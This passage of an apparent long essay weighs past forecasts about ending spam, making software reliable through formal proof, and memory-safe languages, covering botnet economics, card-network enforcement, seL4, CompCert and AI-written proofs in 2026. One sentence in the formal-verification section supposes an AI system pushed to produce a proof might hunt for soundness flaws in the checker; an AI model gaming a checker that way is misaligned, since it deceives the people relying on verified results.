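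The edited spam went to the same people, but its links led to websites that the researchers ran. One was a close copy of the online pharmacy that Storm normally advertised. Visitors could browse and fill a shopping cart, but got an error page when they clicked on "Checkout", so nobody handed over card details. The researchers counted each of these clicks as a sale. They also filtered out automated visits, many of them from other people studying spam. The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008, with these results:

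| Stage | Number | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 | 1,000,000 |
| Messages that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 238,000 |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 30 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.08 |

The lowest response rate Graham cited was 15 per million emails. The rate of attempted purchases in 2008 was about 190 times lower. Graham had thought a hundredfold cut might put spammers out of business, but the owners of the Storm botnet kept sending spam despite this larger fall.

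The two rates may not measure the same thing. Graham wrote of people who "respond", which could mean buying something or clicking a link. If it meant clicking, Storm's rate of 30 visits per million was twice his figure. Rates also vary widely between campaigns. Kanich and colleagues mention a spammer who reportedly made 360 sales per million messages advertising a herbal stimulant in about 2003. They warn strongly against applying their own rate to other campaigns, and 28 purchases is a small sample. The comparison can't show how much filters reduced responses, but it shows that a spam operation could continue with very few sales.

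#### The filters worked where people had them

The researchers also had Storm send its spam to their own test accounts. Of the pharmacy messages sent to Gmail, 0.00683% reached the inbox, or about one in 15,000. Yahoo let through about one in 58,000 and Hotmail none. A commercial filter in the researchers' department, on a slightly permissive setting, let through about one in 760. All of these filters blocked more than the 99.5% in Graham's calculation. The results cover one campaign over a short period, so they don't show which service was best.

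If every mailbox had been as well protected as Gmail's, the campaign would presumably have sold almost nothing. But the three free services accounted for only about a sixth of the addresses on Storm's lists. Kanich and colleagues compared how often different mail domains accepted Storm's messages and found many lightly targeted domains that appeared to have no effective defence. The evidence is indirect because a server can accept a message and then file it as junk, as Gmail often did. Still, it fits Graham's warning that spam would continue as long as the few people who buy from it could see it.

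#### Why sending still paid

A spam campaign makes money if its conversion rate (sales per message) times the profit per sale exceeds the cost of sending a message. The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages. Pharmacy spammers typically worked on commission for a separate business that handled the orders. Kanich and colleagues assume an equal split of the revenue, which would leave the spammer about $3.93 per million messages.

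The study cites reports that contractors charged a little under $80 per million spam messages. At that price, the campaign would have cost more than $25,000 and lost nearly all of it. Hiring a contractor would have made sense only if the price had been 20 times lower.

The owners of the Storm botnet were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves. The pharmacy spam went to almost the same mix of mail providers as the messages that spread Storm to new computers, and only the botnet's owners would have had a reason to send those. Sending another million messages cost the owners almost nothing because they used other people's computers and internet connections. Kanich and colleagues guess that the main expense was the labour of two or three good programmers. They estimate that the whole botnet earned about $7,000 a day from pharmacy sales and that its self-spreading campaigns could add between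 3,500 and 8,500 computers a day.

Anti-spam measures had helped create this arrangement. When mail companies began to block the addresses of known spammers, spammers switched to sending from thousands of infected machines that were not yet on any list. They responded to filters that examined the text by writing software that made every message different. Filtering also gave them a reason to send more, so effective filters can increase the amount of spam sent. If sending is almost free and a filter stops half the messages that used to get through, a spammer can make up the lost sales by sending twice as many.

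Graham's reasoning had some merit. Kanich and colleagues suspected that profit margins were thin enough for new defences to hurt spammers, and the figures suggest that anyone who had to pay $80 per million messages could no longer make a living from this kind of spam. The business survived because some spammers found a much cheaper way of sending, which Graham's calculation did not include.

### Who paid for the spam that people never saw

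Spam also harmed people whose computers were not infected. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million, or about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue. The true ratio may be higher, because the costs are for the United States alone and the revenue is worldwide. In a working-paper version, Reiley and Rao put the equivalent ratio for car theft at about a third of this.

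This large gap helps explain why spam lasted. Spammers compare their revenue only with their own costs, so they will keep sending spam even when it earns them almost no profit and does great damage to everyone else. Rao and Reiley also reviewed proposals for ending spam and warned that these may go wrong by assuming spammers won't adapt.

### Following the money to the banks

By 2010 specialists handled different parts of the spam business. Many spammers worked as affiliates, advertising an online shop for a commission while an affiliate programme ran the website, took payments and arranged delivery. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the part of this business hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites, and bought goods from shops selling medicines, imitation luxury products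 and pirated software.

One of their purchases shows how many businesses a single sale could involve. The Grum botnet sent an email advertising Viagra. Its link used a web address registered through a Russian company and led to a shop on a machine in Brazil. The payment page came from a computer in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

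Most of these links were easy to replace. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and criminals could buy access to a thousand infected computers in Asia for $5 to $10. Card payments were harder to replace, because few banks would knowingly accept such risky customers, and the merchant account a shop needs to take cards took days or weeks to set up. The researchers found that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study, with shops weighted by how much spam advertised them, not by sales. They proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks involved. With a few test purchases, investigators could update such a blacklist faster than the shops could find new banks.

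#### What happened when card networks acted

Something close to this soon happened. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods. Trademark owners also began making test purchases and reporting the results to the card networks, which then pressed each shop's bank to act. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes through this period and completed 429 orders to see which banks took the money.

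Sellers of pirated software suffered most, because one large software company pursued every programme in the trade and complained again each time a programme found a new bank. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later the forum reported that every such programme had closed, although at least two survived by removing the company's products from their shops.

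Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough and did less damage. Across both trades, accounts usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. When McCoy and colleagues next tried to buy from the same programme, they could no longer buy anything in 21% of cases after a complaint, compared with 18% when an account had closed without one. The difference was mostly in how often programmes had to change banks, which was 69% of cases after a complaint and 46% otherwise. Changing banks was expensive because banks held back part of these merchants' revenue as security, and a programme that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

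Some pharmacies adapted by telephoning new customers before accepting an order, or by asking for a copy of a driving licence or prescription. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generic ones to weaken trademark complaints. Many lied to the card networks about what they were selling. The share of pharmacy payments with the wrong category code rose from about 10% in 2010 to close to 70% by mid-2012. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain.

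Unlike the use of botnets, these adaptations lost the sellers customers. After one programme began asking for photo identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Attempts to switch to PayPal or Bitcoin failed. The contest still continued, and McCoy (2016) described payment processors that screened out investigators' test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. Google (2015) nevertheless counted the disruption of payments to illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software shops among the successes of its academic partners.

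These studies measured shops and bank accounts, so they don't show how much the campaign reduced spam. The campaign also wouldn't have worked on every kind of spam, because someone who steals a password through a fraudulent email doesn't need a merchant account.

### Spam in 2025

Spam still made up 44.99% of email in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026), whose figure is based on data from its own products and includes fraud and malicious software as well as advertising. At least one copy of its full report, *Spam and phishing in 2025*, gives the figure as 99%, which is 44.99% with the first two digits missing. Brightmail's figure for January 2004 was 60%, but the two companies count different mail, so the share may not have fallen. However, Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2025* (2025), which counts reported attacks, found that spam had more than doubled in a year.

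People who use a large mail service see very little spam. Kumaran (2023) wrote in Google's announcement *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software before it reaches an inbox, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If both figures describe the same mail, up to 15 million unwanted messages a day still get through, spread over all of Gmail's users. The percentage is Google's own, and Google doesn't explain in the announcement how it counts the spam it misses.

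#### Sender identification, twenty years later

One of Gates's three remedies, sender authentication, eventually became a requirement for much of the world's email. Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to authenticate them, and Yahoo backed the change. Authentication combines three standards. SPF lets the owner of a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature to each message. DMARC checks that the domain the recipient sees matches one that SPF or DKIM has verified.

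Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* also tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%, and to let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click. Google introduced penalties gradually. In November 2025 it stepped up enforcement, which can include permanently rejecting mail that breaks the rules. The rules don't cover mail to the accounts that businesses and other organisations rent from Google.

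Google's best-known figure on the effect comes from an earlier, weaker rule. In 2022 Gmail began to require some form of authentication for all mail, and Kumaran reported that the number of unauthenticated messages its users received then fell by 75%. This shows that senders respond when a large mail company insists, but it isn't evidence about the 2024 rules. It also doesn't mean that spam fell by 75%, because authentication proves only which domain sent a message, and a spammer can register a domain and authenticate mail from it. Interisle counted nearly 19.5 million domains used in cyberattacks in its 2025 report, up from 8.6 million a year earlier, and criminals had registered over 7.3 million of them in bulk.

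Attackers have also found ways around the two clues that Graham expected filters to rely on, links and headers. According to Kaspersky, they now hide links in QR codes, often inside PDF attachments, which also encourages people to open the links on a phone with weaker security than an office computer. To get past checks on headers, they exploit the reputation of legitimate senders. In one scheme, fraudsters used OpenAI's feature for inviting colleagues to a team, so their messages came from genuine OpenAI addresses.

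### Two verdicts

Graham's main forecast failed as a prediction about traffic. Filters became better than his forecast required, and the largest mail services gave them to everybody by default, but spammers kept sending. Gates's forecast also failed by this measure, both in January 2006 and twenty years later.

The forecasts did much better when judged by what reaches the inbox. Graham's fallback prediction, that people would see less spam, came true. Sundwall's "almost an afterthought" fairly describes spam for many Gmail users today, although this took longer than two years and was due in large part to filters. Looking back at Gates's promise, Duncan noted that people with modern filters could say the problem had largely gone from their daily lives, even though spam still used up bandwidth and storage around the world.

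The inbox measure suits advertising better than fraud. Each advertisement for pills is a small nuisance, so stopping 99.9% of them removes nearly all of the harm. But a single phishing message that tricks someone into giving away a password or money can do great harm. Kaspersky attributes one in ten attacks on businesses to phishing. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* from APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, counted 3.8 million attacks in 2025, up slightly from 3.76 million in 2024. This count is imperfect because some mail systems now stop users from forwarding suspicious messages to APWG.

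The checklist gives the following result. The entries for Gates rest on press reports of his remarks.

| Precondition | Graham, 2002 | Gates, 2004 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts | Everyone, including the few who buy | Most senders and mail companies, though he did not say so | Large services filter by default, but many small domains seemed unprotected in 2008 |
| Who pays and who benefits | Mail companies would save on equipment | Senders of unwanted mail would pay | Recipients and mail companies paid far more than spammers earned |
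| Shared standards | Hardly needed | Essential, but not mentioned | Gmail required authentication of bulk mail from 2024 |
| Existing stock | Old mail programs not discussed | Old mail systems not discussed | Kumaran still complained of "antiquated and inconsistent systems" in 2023 |
| Maintenance | Filters would keep learning from new spam | Not mentioned at Davos | Mail companies have had to keep improving their defences |
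| Liability or enforcement | None | None beyond the fees | Card networks fined banks, and Gmail rejected mail |
| Definition of success | Spammers stop sending, with no date | "Solved" in two years | Failure by traffic, near-success by inbox |
| Adaptation | New wording, but no cheaper way of sending | Not mentioned | Botnets, disposable domains, QR codes and borrowed addresses |

Enforcement came from companies that could refuse to do business with an offender. Visa could threaten a bank's right to handle card payments, and Google could reject a sender's mail. Google has this power partly because so many people use Gmail, and spam contributed to that. Neither forecast mentioned that spam could help concentrate email in a few companies. Reiley and Rao argue that it did, because fighting spam costs a large mail company less per user than a small one.

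Graham's $22,000 was the price that a spammer charged his customers. The forecast depended on the spammer's own cost of sending the messages staying above $220, but Graham had no figure for that cost. An auditor in 2002 could have noticed this gap, but could not have foreseen Storm.

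## Formal verification: forecasts that proof would make software reliable

A mathematical proof about a program can cover every input the program could receive, including those that no tester or attacker has thought of. Since the late 1960s, computer scientists have predicted that such proofs would make software reliable. Verified programs do have very few bugs in the parts that the proofs cover, but for about fifty years few people outside research used the method. In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would change this, and within a year AI systems had proved security properties of widely used software.

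### Proving one line of code

Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, set out the standard method in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). It attaches two statements to a piece of code, one about what is true before the code runs and one about what is true afterwards. Here is a line that a bank might use to subtract a withdrawal from an account:

{balance ≥ amount}  balance := balance − amount  {balance ≥ 0}

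The symbol := means "becomes". Programmers call the statement on the left the precondition (a different sense from the preconditions of a forecast) and the one on the right the postcondition. Together they mean that if the account holds at least the amount withdrawn, it won't be overdrawn afterwards.

Hoare's rule for such a line works backwards from the postcondition, balance ≥ 0. It replaces "balance" with the expression that the line assigns to it, giving balance − amount ≥ 0, which must be true before the line runs. This is equivalent to the precondition, balance ≥ amount, so the proof is complete. The proof covers every balance and amount, whereas a test checks one pair of numbers at a time.

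Proofs of two consecutive lines combine into a proof of both if the postcondition of the first line is the precondition of the second. Loops are harder because the number of passes may not be known in advance. The person writing the proof has to find an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, and this can take a lot of skill.

The bank example also shows what a correct proof can miss. If the amount is −100, an empty account meets the precondition, and the "withdrawal" adds 100 to it. The specification should have required a positive amount. It is also too weak, since the line balance := 0 would satisfy it while erasing the customer's savings. And the proof assumes that the computer does ordinary arithmetic and that no other program changes the balance at the same time.

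### The forecasts of Hoare and Dijkstra

Hoare thought proofs could help with three of the most pressing problems in programming: reliability, documentation and compatibility. If the program, the hardware and the compiler (which translates source code into machine instructions) were all proved correct, people could rely on the results with "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". He gave no date, and warned that proving programs would be difficult even for very good programmers and might suit only simple designs.

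In *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that well before the end of the 1970s, programmers would be able to build the most demanding systems of the day with a few percent of the labour they then required. These systems would also be "virtually free of bugs". He wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together instead of proving the program afterwards, and he thought this would be cheaper than debugging.

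Dijkstra's forecast had a date, a mechanism and something close to a threshold, so it could be tested, and by 1980 it had clearly failed. He had said it depended on three conditions: the world had to recognise the need for change, the economic need had to be strong enough, and the change had to be technically feasible. He offered six arguments for feasibility and said much less about the other two.

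### The objection that nobody would read the proofs

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the whole idea of formal verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). Mathematicians, they argued, come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, look for counterexamples and use the result in their own work. A written proof alone is not enough, since published proofs often contain mistakes. Proofs of program correctness are so long and dull, they argued, that nobody will check them in these ways, so nobody has good reason to trust them. They added that the specification of a real system would be about as intricate as the system itself, and that real programs keep changing.

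Dijkstra called an early version of the article "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". He has turned out to be closer to the truth than De Millo and colleagues about the reading of proofs, because a computer can check every step, however dull, and people then need to trust only the checking program, which can be small. Somebody still has to read the specification and think about whether it describes what anyone wanted, since a computer can't check that. The article's remarks about specifications and changing programs have held up much better than its remarks about proofs.

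### Reliable software without proof

By 1996 Hoare himself had noticed that the expected disaster had not happened. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* he observed that systems with tens of millions of lines of code were running continuously, with thousands of updates a year. He wrote that an analysis by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie had traced only about ten deaths to software errors.

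He credited methods familiar from other branches of engineering. Programmers reviewed each other's designs, tested the parts most likely to fail, removed errors from products already in use and added checks to catch faults as they occurred. Proof had played little direct part, though he thought the theory behind it had helped programmers think clearly.

Hoare's reassessment was honest, but it judged software by its record of accidental failures, a measure that favours unproved software. Testing and bug reports remove the faults that testers and ordinary users run into. Attackers look for inputs that an ordinary user would never send, and a program can run for years without trouble until someone finds one. Hoare's evidence was therefore a poor guide to how the same software would fare under attack.

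### What people proved and where the bugs remained

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system that controls what all other programs may do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced the proof in 2009. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code. Klein and colleagues reported that testing had found 16 defects before the proof began, and that the proof uncovered another 144.

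The seL4 project publishes the assumptions on which its proof rests. *What the Proofs Assume* explains that faults can still occur in the things the proof assumes, and argues that checking a short list of assumptions is far easier than checking thousands of lines of code. The 2009 proof, for example, assumed that the compiler was correct. The team has since extended the proof to the compiled machine code for some types of processor.

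CompCert, developed by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy, is a compiler for C with a proof that the machine code does what the source code says. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr reported testing it and ten other compilers with a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they found more than 325 bugs.

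Some of those bugs were in CompCert. One group was in its front end, which first reads the source code and which Leroy had not yet proved correct. Another came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. The model set no limit on the size of certain numbers, so CompCert produced some that were too large for the 16-bit space in an instruction. The team spent about six years of processor time testing the proved middle part and found no bugs there, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in that part. Leroy responded to the findings by proving more of the front end.

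In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which keep data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. None was in the verified protocols themselves. One of the tool bugs could cause the tool to accept an incorrect program if the prover crashed. The bugs could crash servers or give clients wrong answers.

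People still find bugs in these three places:

- **Specifications.** Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports a wrong rounding constant in the specification of libcrux, a verified cryptographic library. Symbolic Software is in a bitter dispute with Cryspen, the library's maker, but anyone can compare a constant with the published standard.
- **Unproved code.** A programmer writing at kirancodes.me bombarded a verified version of the compression library zlib with random data and found a memory error in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs rely on. Lean is a programming language and proof checker.
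- **Tools.** Lean's checker had a soundness bug, meaning a flaw that could let it accept a false proof, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions.

### What the successful projects had that others lacked

These systems are impressive, but they had advantages that are rare in ordinary software. One is that their builders could write a specification. Experts can describe the job of an operating system kernel or a compiler in mathematical terms, but nobody can do the same for a pleasant booking website. In *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026), Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, lists things that even a good specification language cannot express, and observes that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Writing a specification is even harder for people who hope to prove AI systems safe.

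Their requirements also changed little. The C language changes slowly, so Leroy could spend years on a proof without it becoming outdated. Small changes to seL4 usually took little effort to re-verify, but Klein and colleagues reported that one feature that affected many parts of the kernel took them a person-year or more to re-verify, although it changed little of the code. A company that changes its product every week could not have worked that way.

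Research funders supported much of the early work on formal verification because they wanted to know whether it was possible. Commercial buyers have been harder to find. Kleppmann writes that formal methods are uncommon even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft. He argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, partly because users bear the cost of the bugs.

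### Kleppmann's forecast

Kleppmann predicted on 8 December 2025 that formal verification was "likely to go mainstream in the foreseeable future". He gave three reasons:

1. AI will make verification vastly cheaper. Language models were already getting good at writing proofs, and he expected them to need no expert guidance within a few years.
2. AI creates a need for verification. People cannot carefully review all the code that AI writes, so he would rather have the AI prove that its code is correct.
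3. Proof suits the weaknesses of language models. If a model invents a nonsensical step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

The third and most original reason is that a small program, the proof checker, automatically catches a model's confident mistakes. In most jobs those mistakes are dangerous because a person has to notice them. Kleppmann thought it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker. The soundness bug in Lean shows that this is slightly too strong, and an AI system pushed to produce a proof might search for such flaws. Even so, repairing and hardening one checker is much easier than reading millions of lines of proof.

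Kleppmann wrote that the challenge would move to the specification, and that the limiting factor might soon be "the culture change required" for people to see that the methods had become practical. His forecast therefore states more of its preconditions than Dijkstra's did, and it does not promise software without bugs. Its weakness is that it gives no threshold for "mainstream" and no end date for "the foreseeable future". A testable version might be that, by the end of 2030, AI-written proofs will bring to 20% the share of new commercial software released with a machine-checked proof against a specification that a person has reviewed. Kleppmann might well choose another number.

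His economic argument fits into a simple inequality. Let *B* be the expected cost of the bugs that a proof would prevent, *s* the share of that cost that the developer bears, *P* the cost of the proof and *S* the cost of writing and reviewing the specification. Verification pays for the developer if:

*s* × *B* > *P* + *S*

AI reduces *P*, the cost of the proof. Consider a hypothetical 10,000-line program whose bugs would cost $4 million, of which the developer would bear a tenth. At seL4's rate, the proof would take 23 person-years, or about $3.4 million at $150,000 a year. Suppose the specification takes another three person-years, or $450,000. Verification would save the developer only $400,000, so it would not pay even if the proof were free. If the developer bore a fifth of the cost of the bugs, verification with a free proof would pay. For society, preventing the bugs would be worth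 slightly more than the combined cost of the specification and a handwritten proof.

AI removes the labour of proof, which was by far the largest expense for seL4. It does not remove the need to write a specification or settle who pays for bugs. It may help when requirements change, because a machine can redo a proof overnight, but only after somebody has updated the specification.

### AI-written proofs in 2026

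Kleppmann's claim about cost has held up very well so far. In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed random data into a program and check for failures. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the team automatically converted these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that the program would not fail on any input up to 64 megabytes.

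The proofs come to about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. While writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The team worked directly on compiled machine code, so the owners of old libraries did not have to rewrite anything, which removes much of the problem of existing code.

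The guarantee is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that it applies to 239 specific entry points in the libraries, on a modelled computer. It covers crashes, failed internal checks and memory errors, which memory-safe languages also target, but a library could pass and still compute the wrong answer. OpenNET adds that the guarantee excludes problems caused by programs doing several things at once, code that a program loads while it runs, and faulty hardware.

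Google DeepMind went further on a single product, the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal's core code. The proofs show, for instance, that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. They also connect these guarantees to the machine code that a processor runs. According to the paper, nobody had done this before for a widely used cryptographic protocol without altering its code.

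The work took four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). It covered a small test program that uses Signal's code for one-to-one messages, but not how Signal generates keys. To check the specification, the team put two old bugs back into the code, and the agents proved that each one broke a security guarantee.

The public project Signal Shot has a wider aim. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, describes it as a joint effort with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify both the Signal protocol and the code that implements it. According to Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026), the organisers announced it at a workshop in Paris in the spring and invited outsiders to contribute.

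AI has also sped up the older kind of project. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports moving Leroy's compiler into Lean in six weeks with a team of coding agents. Translating an existing proof is easier than inventing one, but the translation is still a large piece of work. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), Natalia Klaus, Palina Tolmach and Juan Conejero describe using AI provers on cryptographic code already in commercial use.

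General-purpose agents are less reliable than these projects might suggest. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 software projects with human-checked specifications and asked for both the code and the proofs. The best agent finished 27, but it could not prove any specification in the hardest projects. Agents tended to work on each statement separately, although large proofs need shared intermediate results. The study dates from August, before the Anthropic and DeepMind announcements, and models have improved since.

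### Has verification become mainstream?

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) finds it hard to deny that AI has already made formal verification mainstream, and points to new companies and to enthusiasm among the developers of leading coding tools. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, cites a large rise in Google searches for formal verification. Least Authority, which sells security audits, says in *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) that auditors are using these methods more.

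All of this is evidence of interest, but nobody appears to have measured the share of new commercial software that comes with a proof, which is the figure needed to test Kleppmann's forecast. There are some signs of routine use. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs of part of Signal's code that, in 2025, ran automatically whenever an engineer changed the code and warned if the change broke a proved property. Signal's engineers could maintain the proofs as part of their normal work.

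| Precondition | Dijkstra, 1972 | Kleppmann, 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts | Programmers, once the world sees the need | Software engineers, after a "culture change" | Strong interest, but no good count of users |
| Who pays and who benefits | Economic need must be strong enough | Users bear the cost of bugs, but cheap proof may be worth buying anyway | AI companies ran the largest projects |
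| Shared standards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No agreed meaning of "verified" |
| Existing stock | Concerned with new systems | Mostly concerned with new, AI-written code | Proofs of machine code can cover old libraries |
| Maintenance | Cheaper, because there would be few bugs | Not discussed | Signal reruns some proofs after each change |
| Liability or enforcement | None | None | Proofs do not change who pays for bugs |
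| Definition of success | "Virtually free of bugs" within the 1970s | "Mainstream", with no date | Success by interest, unknown by use |
| Adaptation | No attacker considered | Not discussed | Attackers can look outside the proof |

### Can AI write the specification too?

If AI could write reliable specifications, it would do most of the work that would remain if Kleppmann's forecast came true. He thought AI might help by translating between ordinary and formal language, and called the risk of losing something in translation "manageable". Several teams have since tested AI on such translation.

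In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an existing system in which a language model writes programs and the checker Dafny verifies them. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the answers to a standard set of programming problems. But about 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a postcondition tied to a separately stated specification. The examples given to the model had no postconditions either, so the result is mainly evidence against using acceptance rates to measure outcomes.

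Their own system gives a fairer test because it rejects any program whose proof has no link to the specification. On two sets of problems, 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed tests that the system had not been given. Vempaty and colleagues show how this can happen, using a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a number that is zero or more, a program that always returns 0 passes. The bank's specification was also too loose to rule out a wrong program.

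*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects other cases. One team asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep copies of its data in agreement on several machines. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which had little to do with etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct grammar and about 46% for matching the real program.

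Tolmach and Klaus also give the example of a false algebraic claim, "3^*x* = 5, so 3^(*x*+2) = 51". The right answer is 45. An AI tool translating the claim into Lean made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, which gives them a reason to stress the need for experts, but readers can check this example by hand.

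People also make mistakes in specifications, so perfection is the wrong standard for AI. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, and this exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. The technique cannot catch specifications that are too weak, because those are easy to satisfy.

AI-written specifications have worked best where someone had already stated the goal in another form. Anthropic's team had fuzz tests, and nearly everyone agrees that a library should not crash. The Linux kernel's version of zlib had a published standard to prove the code against. The team also had Claude write an interpreter for part of Python and compared it with the usual interpreter on 1.7 million random programs. The results matched 99.95% of the time. A company's payroll rules or hospital software often have no such reference, so the specification depends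 on someone who knows the business and can read what the AI has written.

That reading is now a large part of the work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that verifying the results of a cryptography paper took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with a common figure of ten times, and that most of the human effort went into the statements and definitions. DeepMind's proofs about Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. Those lines are three times the length of the seL4 kernel, although the description of the processor can be reused for other programs.

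Keles raises a related worry that echoes De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. People trusted the proofs of seL4 and CompCert partly because other researchers had reviewed and built on them, and partly because their developers had reputations to lose. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, but the number of people available to read the specifications has not grown as much.

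## Memory-safe languages: what they were expected to end and what changed

Proving a program correct requires a specification, which takes skill to write. Using a memory-safe language demands much less, because the language enforces the same memory rules on every program. Programs that break these rules have been a leading source of serious vulnerabilities for decades. In 2023 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in several countries wrote that memory-safe languages "can eliminate memory safety vulnerabilities". That is true, with small exceptions, of code written in those languages. But as a forecast about the world's software, it lacks a deadline and a defined set of programs, and the results so far have depended heavily on who owns the code.

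### Writing past the end of a buffer

Dan Wallach runs a programme on this problem at DARPA, the US military's research agency. In a conference talk, Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, showed a faulty password check in C, the language of most operating systems. This is a slightly altered version:

```
char buffer[8];
int accepted = 0;
strcpy(buffer, typed);
if (strcmp(buffer, "s3cr8tpw") == 0) accepted = 1;
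if (accepted) printf("Welcome!\n");
```

The program reserves eight bytes of memory (a buffer) for the password. `strcpy` then copies in whatever the user typed without checking that it fits. If the computer stores `accepted` immediately after the buffer and the user types nine x's, the ninth lands in `accepted`, which is then no longer zero. The comparison with the real password fails, but C treats any value other than zero as true, so the program prints "Welcome!" anyway. Even the correct password overflows the buffer by one byte, because C adds a zero byte to mark the end of a text. In worse cases, an attacker can use such an overflow to run their own code.

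A language can use a run-time check to prevent programs from accessing memory past the end of a buffer. It stores the length of each buffer, compares every access against it, and stops the program if an access would go past the end. An attacker can then crash the program but can't use the error to break in. A crash can still do a lot of damage. Rust programs also stop when their code assumes a value is present and it turns out to be missing, and Wallach notes that this led to an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025.

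Another common error, use after free, is harder to check for. A program frees a piece of memory but keeps its address, then writes to that address after something else has been stored there. Java prevents this with a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees memory only when nothing refers to it. Garbage collection uses extra memory and can cause pauses, which is awkward in the core of an operating system.

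Rust, which reached its first stable version in 2015, solves the problem before the program runs. Each piece of data has exactly one owner, and Rust frees the data's memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but the compiler rejects the program if a borrower could outlast the owner, or if one part could change the data while another is reading it. Because the compiler does this work in advance, Rust programs run about as fast as C programs. Programmers can mark a block of code "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware, but they must then make sure the block is correct themselves.

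### The promises made for earlier languages

The ideas behind these protections were old. In the 1960s Tony Hoare worked on a compiler that checked every array access, and he later recalled that customers had asked him not to let them turn the checks off. The US Defense Department commissioned Ada, which has similar checks, and required its contractors to use it until 1997. Java arrived in 1995 and became one of the most widely used languages, but operating systems, browsers and network equipment mostly stayed in C and its descendant C++.

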